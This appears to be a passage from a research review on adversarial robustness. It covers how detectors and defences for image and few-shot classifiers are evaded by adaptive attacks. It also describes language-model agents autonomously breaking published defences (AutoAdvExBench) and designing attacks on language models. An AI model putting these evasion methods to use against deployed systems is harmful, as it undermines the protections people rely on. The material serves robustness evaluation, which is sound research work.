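The gradients should be fairly easy to obtain for the autoencoder version of Tan and colleagues' detector, because the filter and the classifier are both neural networks. The bit-reduction version would need a substitute gradient, such as the one BPDA provides.

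The result should be a single figure, the share of target-class queries that the classifier mislabels after learning from a support set that the detector did not flag, with the detector's threshold set to give a stated false-alarm rate. This figure needs a baseline, because the classifier also makes mistakes on clean tasks. Against ProtoNet on mini-ImageNet, with a 5% false-alarm rate, an attacker who altered nothing would score about 32%.

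### How similar detectors have fared

The closest precedent is feature squeezing, a detector for ordinary classifiers. Tan and colleagues took their median filter and bit reduction from it. Feature squeezing compares the classifier's output on an image with its output on filtered copies of it, and flags the image if the difference is large. A simplified version was 98.8% accurate on MNIST and 87.5% accurate on CIFAR-10 against attacks that were not designed to evade it.

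In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) designed an attack against the full detector. It follows gradients through two copies of the classifier, one of which receives the image after median filtering. Bit reduction has no useful gradient, so the attack omits this step when computing gradients but applies it when checking whether an image would escape detection. The attack succeeded on all 100 images sampled from each dataset. On CIFAR-10, the attacked images had an average detector score of 0.168, which is less suspicious than the clean images' average of 0.225.

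Evading feature squeezing did require larger changes, with an average Euclidean length of 0.601 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.214 without filtering. This is still less than the length of about 1.74 produced by changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, although some pixels in the attacked images may have changed by more than that. Sharma and Chen (2018), in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, evaded the detector on both datasets by using stronger settings of existing attacks.

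Bryniarski and colleagues attacked four more recent detectors under a fixed budget. One of them, the Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector, also works by comparison. It runs the image through the ordinary classifier and through a second one that first applies a wavelet transform, and flags the image if the two disagree. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded with the threshold set for a false-alarm rate of 5%. Each attack had to produce a wrong label chosen in advance, which is harder than producing just any wrong label.

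| Detector | Original tests | New attack, 2.55/255 | New attack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | 2 | 100 | 100 |
| Dense Layer Analysis | at most 13 | 83 | 100 |
| Sensitivity Inconsistency | at most 9 | 93 | 100 |
| Steganalysis | 3 | 99 | 100 |

The last row is less certain than the others because Bryniarski and colleagues rebuilt that detector and replaced its final stage with a small neural network. For the Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector, they used the designers' code and trained models. Their attack on it succeeded 98% of the time at 8/255, even with the threshold set to reject half of all clean images.

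Carlini and Wagner's study is the broadest, covering ten detectors. Six did much worse than their designers had believed, even against an attack that wasn't designed to evade them. Attacks designed for each detector got past all ten. Five detectors gave no extra protection, three forced the attacker to make slightly larger changes, and two helped only on simple datasets. One of the ten blurs the image before classifying it, which restored the correct label for 80% of the images altered by an ordinary attack. Carlini and Wagner then treated the blur as an extra layer of the network and attacked the combined network, which took no larger changes than attacking the network without the blur.

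Autoencoders have had trouble as well. *MagNet* (2017) uses them to detect attacked images and to repair them. It worked against Carlini and Wagner's usual attack, but *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against $L_1$-based Adversarial Examples* (2018) reports that the default version neither detected nor corrected about 70% of the images made with EAD, an attack that measures the size of a change differently from Carlini and Wagner's.

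### Whether this detector would hold

All of those detectors protect ordinary classifiers against altered query images, so their failures do not prove that a detector of poisoned support sets will fail. To evade such a detector, the attacker has to find one set of changes that misleads the classifier in tasks not yet drawn and keeps the detector's score low whichever image it holds out. These two aims may conflict. Suppose that in the toy task the clean images all lie at 0 and a perfect filter always restores them. If the attacker moves four images to −1.1 and the held-out one to −0.55, the held-out image is equally far from the filtered and unfiltered averages, so $U$ is zero. But the detector might hold out any of the five, and the images cannot all lie half as far out as the average of the others unless none has moved. On a line, therefore, no harmful change could pass every check.

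A real filter is not perfect, and a real feature space has many more dimensions in which the attacker can search for a way to evade detection. The attacker also controls five images instead of one, which amounts to 138,240 pixel values at the 96-by-96 size that Tan and colleagues used for ProtoNet and CAN.

In the paper's own results with CAN and the noise filter, the AUROC for the Carlini–Wagner variant was 0.007 on mini-ImageNet and 0.024 on CUB. The poisoned images were more stable under the filter than clean ones, although the attack was not designed to do this. The autoencoder is a far better filter than noise, but these results show that a support set can harm a few-shot classifier and still get a low score from a detector of this design.

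The detector could also be useful without stopping every attack. Suppose the attacker in the toy task finds a weaker change that moves the images left by 0.7, and the filter undoes only 0.2 of that. For a held-out image at −0.4, the squared distance changes from 0.09 to 0.01, so $U$ is 0.08 and the set passes. The boundary moves from 2 to 1.65, whereas the full attack on this one class would have moved it to 1.45. The detector misses the weaker attack, but the attacker does about a third less damage in order to evade it. A test that reported only whether the detector flagged the set would not show this benefit.

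On the evidence so far, the detector is a good safeguard against attackers who don't know about it. I expect it to catch far fewer attacks by those who do than its AUROC of 0.999 suggests, because similar detectors have consistently failed against such attackers. Training the detector on attacks designed to evade it might help, as *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) proposes for ordinary classifiers. This would mean training its autoencoder on attacked images, which Tan and colleagues deliberately avoided.

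## Large re-evaluations of ordinary image classifiers

Researchers have tailored attacks to more than thirty published defences of ordinary image classifiers, but hardly anyone has done this for few-shot defences. These re-tests are the best evidence of how often a favourable first test is wrong. The main studies date from 2018 to 2020, so the failure rates they report reflect how designers tested defences at that time.

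### Nine defences from one conference

In 2018 the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference, accepted nine papers on defences whose designers claimed robustness to white-box attackers but offered no certificate. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner attacked all nine defences rather than selecting the ones that looked weak.

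| Defence | Images | Accuracy under their attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Recodes brightness in coarse steps | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Transforms the image, for example by removing noise | ImageNet | 0% |
| Randomly switches off parts of the network | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Randomly resizes and pads the image | ImageNet | 0% |
| Detects altered images | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
| Moves the image towards typical images | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
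| DefenseGAN | MNIST | 55% |
| Adversarial training, partly on images made on another model | CIFAR-10 | 15% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | CIFAR-10 | 47% |

All the defences except the two forms of adversarial training relied on gradient masking. Techniques for getting around it, such as substitute gradients and averaging over random draws, defeated six of these seven defences completely and DefenseGAN partly. The attacks stayed within the limits set by each defence's designers. On ImageNet, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner took on the harder task of making the classifier give a wrong label chosen in advance. Some of the designers recommend combining their defence with adversarial training, but the table gives results for the defence alone.

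Although DefenseGAN kept 55% accuracy, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner put the accuracy of its underlying principle at 0%. They say the theoretically optimal attack fails in practice only because of imperfections in the defence. Goldblum and colleagues tested the same clean-up defence on a few-shot classifier, where it kept 28.05% accuracy.

The attacks did not disprove the claims made for Madry and colleagues' adversarial training with PGD. The other form of adversarial training, which trained the final model on images altered to fool an earlier model and images from a single-step attack, did much worse. It kept only 15% accuracy even though the attacker had about half the usual budget, so a defence can have useful gradients and still be weak.

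### Thirteen defences with adaptive tests

Tramèr and colleagues say that the share of new defences whose designers tested them with adaptive attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. To find out whether these tests had become reliable, they chose thirteen peer-reviewed defences from three leading conferences, each illustrating a different idea. They report on all the defences they first chose, whatever the outcome.

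The attacks circumvented all thirteen defences. In most cases, the defended classifier did no better under attack than a baseline model without the defence. All but one of the teams that designed the defences agreed that the attacks worked, and the remaining team did not reply.

Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques. Their attacks were consistently simpler than those the defences' designers had tried, and were usually gradient descent with a better loss. They conclude that the designers had used the available tools poorly. A section headed "adaptive attacks" in a paper on a defence turned out to be weak evidence of robustness.

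One of the thirteen, k-Winners-Take-All, replaces a standard part of the network with a rule that keeps only the $k$ largest signals in each layer:

$$\phi_k(y)_j = \begin{cases} y_j & \text{if } y_j \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A small change to the image can alter which signals the classifier keeps, making its scores jump. The gradient gives only the slope between jumps, so it may point the wrong way.

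Suppose a query lies on a line and the wrong class's score is 1.05 below the right class's. As the query moves right, this gap widens by 0.05 over each stretch of 0.1 and then narrows by 0.15 at a jump. The net narrowing is 0.1 per stretch, so a move of 1.2 would put the wrong class ahead by 0.15. But between jumps, the gap always narrows to the left, so PGD starting from the original image moves left and fails. An attacker can avoid the problem by comparing scores at points further apart. The gap is 1.0 smaller half a unit to the right of the query than half a unit to the left, which shows that the attack should move right.

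Tramèr and colleagues list the k-winners defence among those for which the choice of search method mattered, and note that attacks using only a model's scores can succeed where gradients are of little use. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) reports that a k-winners network trained on CIFAR-10 had an accuracy of 18.50% under AutoAttack, the standard suite by Croce and Hein, and 7.40% under a simple adaptive attack. AutoAttack was enough to show that the defence was weak, but accuracy under it was still more than twice that under the adaptive attack.

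Several designers had also claimed that their defence worked best when combined with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues found that many such combinations were less robust than adversarial training alone. This can happen when the added defence weakens the attack used in training.

### AutoAttack as a stronger fixed test

Croce and Hein drew a different lesson from the broken defences. Even designers who followed the published guidelines often tested badly, so they wanted a test that needed no tuning. AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence, each only on the images that the earlier ones failed to defeat:

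1. Their version of PGD, which adjusts its own step size, with the cross-entropy loss.
2. The same algorithm with their scale-free loss, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn.
3. FAB, which looks for the smallest change that crosses a boundary, also aimed at nine classes.
4. Square Attack, a random search that uses the model's scores and no gradients.

The first three attacks are gradient-based and use 100 steps per run, and the last is a random search that makes 5,000 queries. An image that is still classified correctly after all four attacks has faced 1,900 gradient-based steps as well as the random search, compared with 20 steps in the usual few-shot test.

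The variety guards against different faults. For example, a loss that does well on average may fail badly on one model. Croce and Hein compared losses on 43 models using ordinary PGD. The plain difference between the two leading scores gave almost the same average robust accuracy as their scale-free loss, but on individual models it was up to 21 points worse and never more than 5 points better.

Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but one case, robust accuracy was lower than the designers had reported. The difference exceeded 10 percentage points in 13 of 49 cases and 30 percentage points in 8.

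These figures compare one fixed test with others, since AutoAttack runs the same procedure on every model. Weak tests had greatly overstated robustness, and a better fixed test revealed much of the error without anyone studying the defences. So a poor result for 20-step PGD doesn't mean that every fixed attack is a poor test. But AutoAttack's scores are upper limits on robustness, and the comparison doesn't show how much further an adaptive attack would have lowered them.

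### The dispute about standard tests

*RobustBench* uses AutoAttack to maintain a public ranking of robust classifiers, which drew on more than 120 evaluations by 2021. Croce and colleagues run the test themselves instead of relying on designers' figures, and they also accept results from outside attacks. They say an earlier project, RobustML, relied entirely on outsiders to attack the listed defences and received too few submissions to stay up to date.

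A shared test also makes scores easier to compare. Suppose two defences each have a true robust accuracy of 30%. An expert spends a month attacking the first and reduces its score to 32%, while the second defence's designers spend an afternoon attacking it and reduce its score to 50%. Ranking the defences by these scores would put the second far ahead only because its attackers had less skill and made less effort.

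A common attack can still overstate the robustness of some defences far more than that of others, so Croce and colleagues exclude three kinds of model from the ranking: those with mostly zero gradients, those that make random choices, and those that run an optimisation loop when they classify. They argue that such defences usually make attacks harder without making the classifier much more robust, and that each needs a tailored attack to be tested properly. AutoAttack also flags results that may be unreliable, and the researchers then invite adaptive attacks.

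For the models that remain, AutoAttack agrees closely with other strong tests. The three highest-ranked CIFAR-10 models in the 2021 version scored 66.58%, 65.88% and 64.64% under AutoAttack, and their lowest scores under any test were 66.56%, 65.87% and 64.58%. However, the additional attack was also a standard one, run by the models' own designers. The agreement makes a large error less likely, but an attack designed against these models might have lowered the scores further.

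Croce and colleagues accept that some defences need adaptive attacks, and Tramèr and colleagues don't object to running standard ones first. The two groups disagree about how much of the testing can be automated. Tramèr and colleagues maintain that adaptive attacks cannot be, because no single strategy would have defeated all thirteen defences they studied.

Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack*, automated a limited form of adjustment. Their program first attacks a model from random starting points and records which changes to the model's scores led to success. It then favours similar starting points in later rounds. On some models, the successful attacks tended to begin by raising the score of the true class. This initially works against the attack, but it may move the search away from misleading gradients. The program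 also stops attacking the images that seem hardest to defeat and uses the saved steps on the rest.

On nearly 50 defended models, this method produced lower robust accuracy than existing methods in every case, with about a tenth of the steps on average. Despite its name, it is still a stock attack by the definition used here, because it applies the same procedure to every defence. But its success weakens the case for a strict division between stock and adaptive attacks, because a program can learn some facts about a model that a human attacker would otherwise have to discover.

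Researchers still often use fixed suites of attacks to support new defences. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) presents a network of coupled oscillators, which start in random states and pull each other towards agreement. The paper reports 76.63% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 under a version of AutoAttack for randomised models, which averages gradients over 20 random draws. It also reports tests with PGD, Square Attack, replayed images and random noise. Averaging over the random states is the only part of these tests designed around the oscillators.

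When Habibi and colleagues increased the number of dimensions in each oscillator from two to four, clean accuracy rose but robust accuracy fell sharply. They see this as evidence that robustness depends on a narrow range of dynamics. The same pattern could also appear if the gradients were misleading with two dimensions and useful with four. Their checks for gradient masking make this explanation less likely, but an attack built for the network would be a more convincing test.

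Fixed and adaptive attacks can still give very different results in recent work. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) describes attacks on images of web pages that AI agents use for shopping. When the attacker ignored the defence, accuracy was 40.0% with JPEG compression as the defence and 39.6% with added noise. Attacks designed around each defence reduced it to 8.3% and 12.1%, respectively. The lower figures count the worst of three attacks on each page, which accounts for some of the drop, and the test used only 60 pages. Even so, the confidence intervals for the fixed and adaptive attacks do not overlap.

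### Whether language models can design the attacks

The claim that nobody can automate adaptive attacks dates from 2020, before language models could write and run programs on their own. Carlini and Tramèr, who had both made the claim, later helped build *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025), which tests it by measuring whether a language model can break published image defences without human help.

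They began with 612,495 papers, almost all those posted to a large research archive over ten years, and narrowed them down to 211 varied defences with public code. Most of the code would not run even after a few hours of work. They were left with 51 working implementations from 46 papers, and added 24 exercises from a course on testing defences. The exercises are real defences rewritten in short, easy-to-follow code.

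The language model receives the defence's code, a working way to run it, 1,000 images and a perturbation budget, and may also receive the paper. It must produce altered versions of the images, using any method. An attack succeeds if it reduces the classifier's accuracy to less than half its clean accuracy, which a program can check by counting correct labels.

General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences. Carlini and colleagues therefore built an agent that works in four stages. It gets the defence to run on an image, makes it possible to compute gradients, tries a single-step attack, and then extends that attack to many steps. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed the first stage for 31 of the 51 real defences, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the last for 11.

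Many failures had little to do with understanding the defence. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, a programming library, because the models kept calling functions that this version lacks. Other failures did involve that understanding. When a defence had misleading gradients, the agent never found a correct remedy, although researchers had published several by 2018. Giving the model a paper that explained how to break the defence helped little.

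The final version, by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), seems to have the newest scores available. The table combines them with the earlier result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

| Attacker | Exercises broken | Real defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Strongest ensemble of agents | 87% | 37% |

The exercises use the same ideas as real defences, so the gap between the columns suggests that messy code was a bigger obstacle than the ideas. But the ranking differs between the columns, so success on tidy exercises is a poor guide to success on published code.

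The agents' score of 37% leaves open whether the other 63% of defences are robust, since a better attacker might have broken them. The score may also understate what the agents achieved, because a defence counts as broken only if its accuracy falls by more than half, and no attack can do that to a truly robust classifier. The top model in the *RobustBench* ranking, for example, had 92.23% accuracy on clean images and would have to fall below about 46% to count as broken, but the strongest reported tests reduced it only to 66.56%. Carlini and colleagues included only a few versions of adversarial training, so this affects the score only slightly. On the other hand, a random search without gradients can break some of the defences, so success against those does not require adaptation.

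Programs broke more than a third of the real defences without help, which contradicts the absolute form of the claim. The results do support the weaker claim that testers in 2025 could not rely on a program to do the work. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) still credited people with the best adaptive attacks. The scores come from 2025 models, so they probably underestimate what current ones could do. In *Claudini* (2026), coding agents designed attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods, and the paper recommends automated searches of this kind as the minimum test of a defence. Nobody appears to have run such a search on the image defences in *AutoAdvExBench* since then, or on few-shot classifiers.

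### How much applies to few-shot classifiers

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner included every paper that met their conditions, and Tramèr and colleagues did not drop any defence because of the results. These studies therefore did not select only defences that researchers suspected were weak, which would have made a high failure rate mean little. The selection does favour unusual ideas, however. Tramèr and colleagues chose one defence from each group that seemed likely to fail for the same reason, and *AutoAdvExBench* also left out most variants of adversarial training. The share of broken defences in these studies is therefore not the probability that the next defence will fail.

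The mix of defences is different in few-shot classification, where most are forms of adversarial training. These are better compared with ordinary adversarially trained classifiers, whose robustness stock attacks have overstated by much less. Madry and colleagues' defence withstood the attacks of 2018, and further standard tests barely reduced the measured robustness of the high-ranked models on *RobustBench*. The results give much stronger grounds for doubting DefenseGAN and the detector by Tan and colleagues, because both resemble the defences that failed. The centroid method by Subramanya and Pirsiavash falls between these two groups, since it combines an adversarially trained network with steps that may distort its gradients.

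Differences in training data limit the comparison even for adversarial training. CIFAR-10 provides 5,000 training images per class, whereas a few-shot classifier may have only five. The best *RobustBench* models also learned from additional or synthetic images. Different tests give these models nearly the same scores, but this may not be true of weaker models. In Goldblum and colleagues' test on mini-ImageNet, 20 restarts lowered the score of an R2-D2 model with ordinary adversarial training by nearly six points, whereas scores at the top of the *RobustBench* ranking changed by hundredths of a point between tests. CLIP is an exception to the shortage of data, because its designers trained it on far more images than CIFAR-10 contains.

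Low scores also make the errors look smaller. AutoAttack lowered eight published results by more than 30 points, but the R2-D2 trained by adversarial querying scored only 31.52% on mini-ImageNet, where a constant answer scores 20%. An overstatement of ten points would be moderate for a CIFAR-10 model at 66%, but it would account for nearly all of this few-shot model's apparent robustness.

These re-evaluations provide almost no direct evidence about poisoned support sets, because the attackers changed only the images that a finished classifier had to label. A query attack on a few-shot classifier is similar, since adaptation is already complete and most of the classifiers then have ordinary gradients. A support attack has to work through adaptation, which in MAML and MetaOptNet is itself an optimisation. Croce and colleagues excluded models with an optimisation loop from their ranking because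 standard attacks on them are unreliable. A standard test for support attacks would face the same difficulty, even on a few-shot classifier with no added defence.
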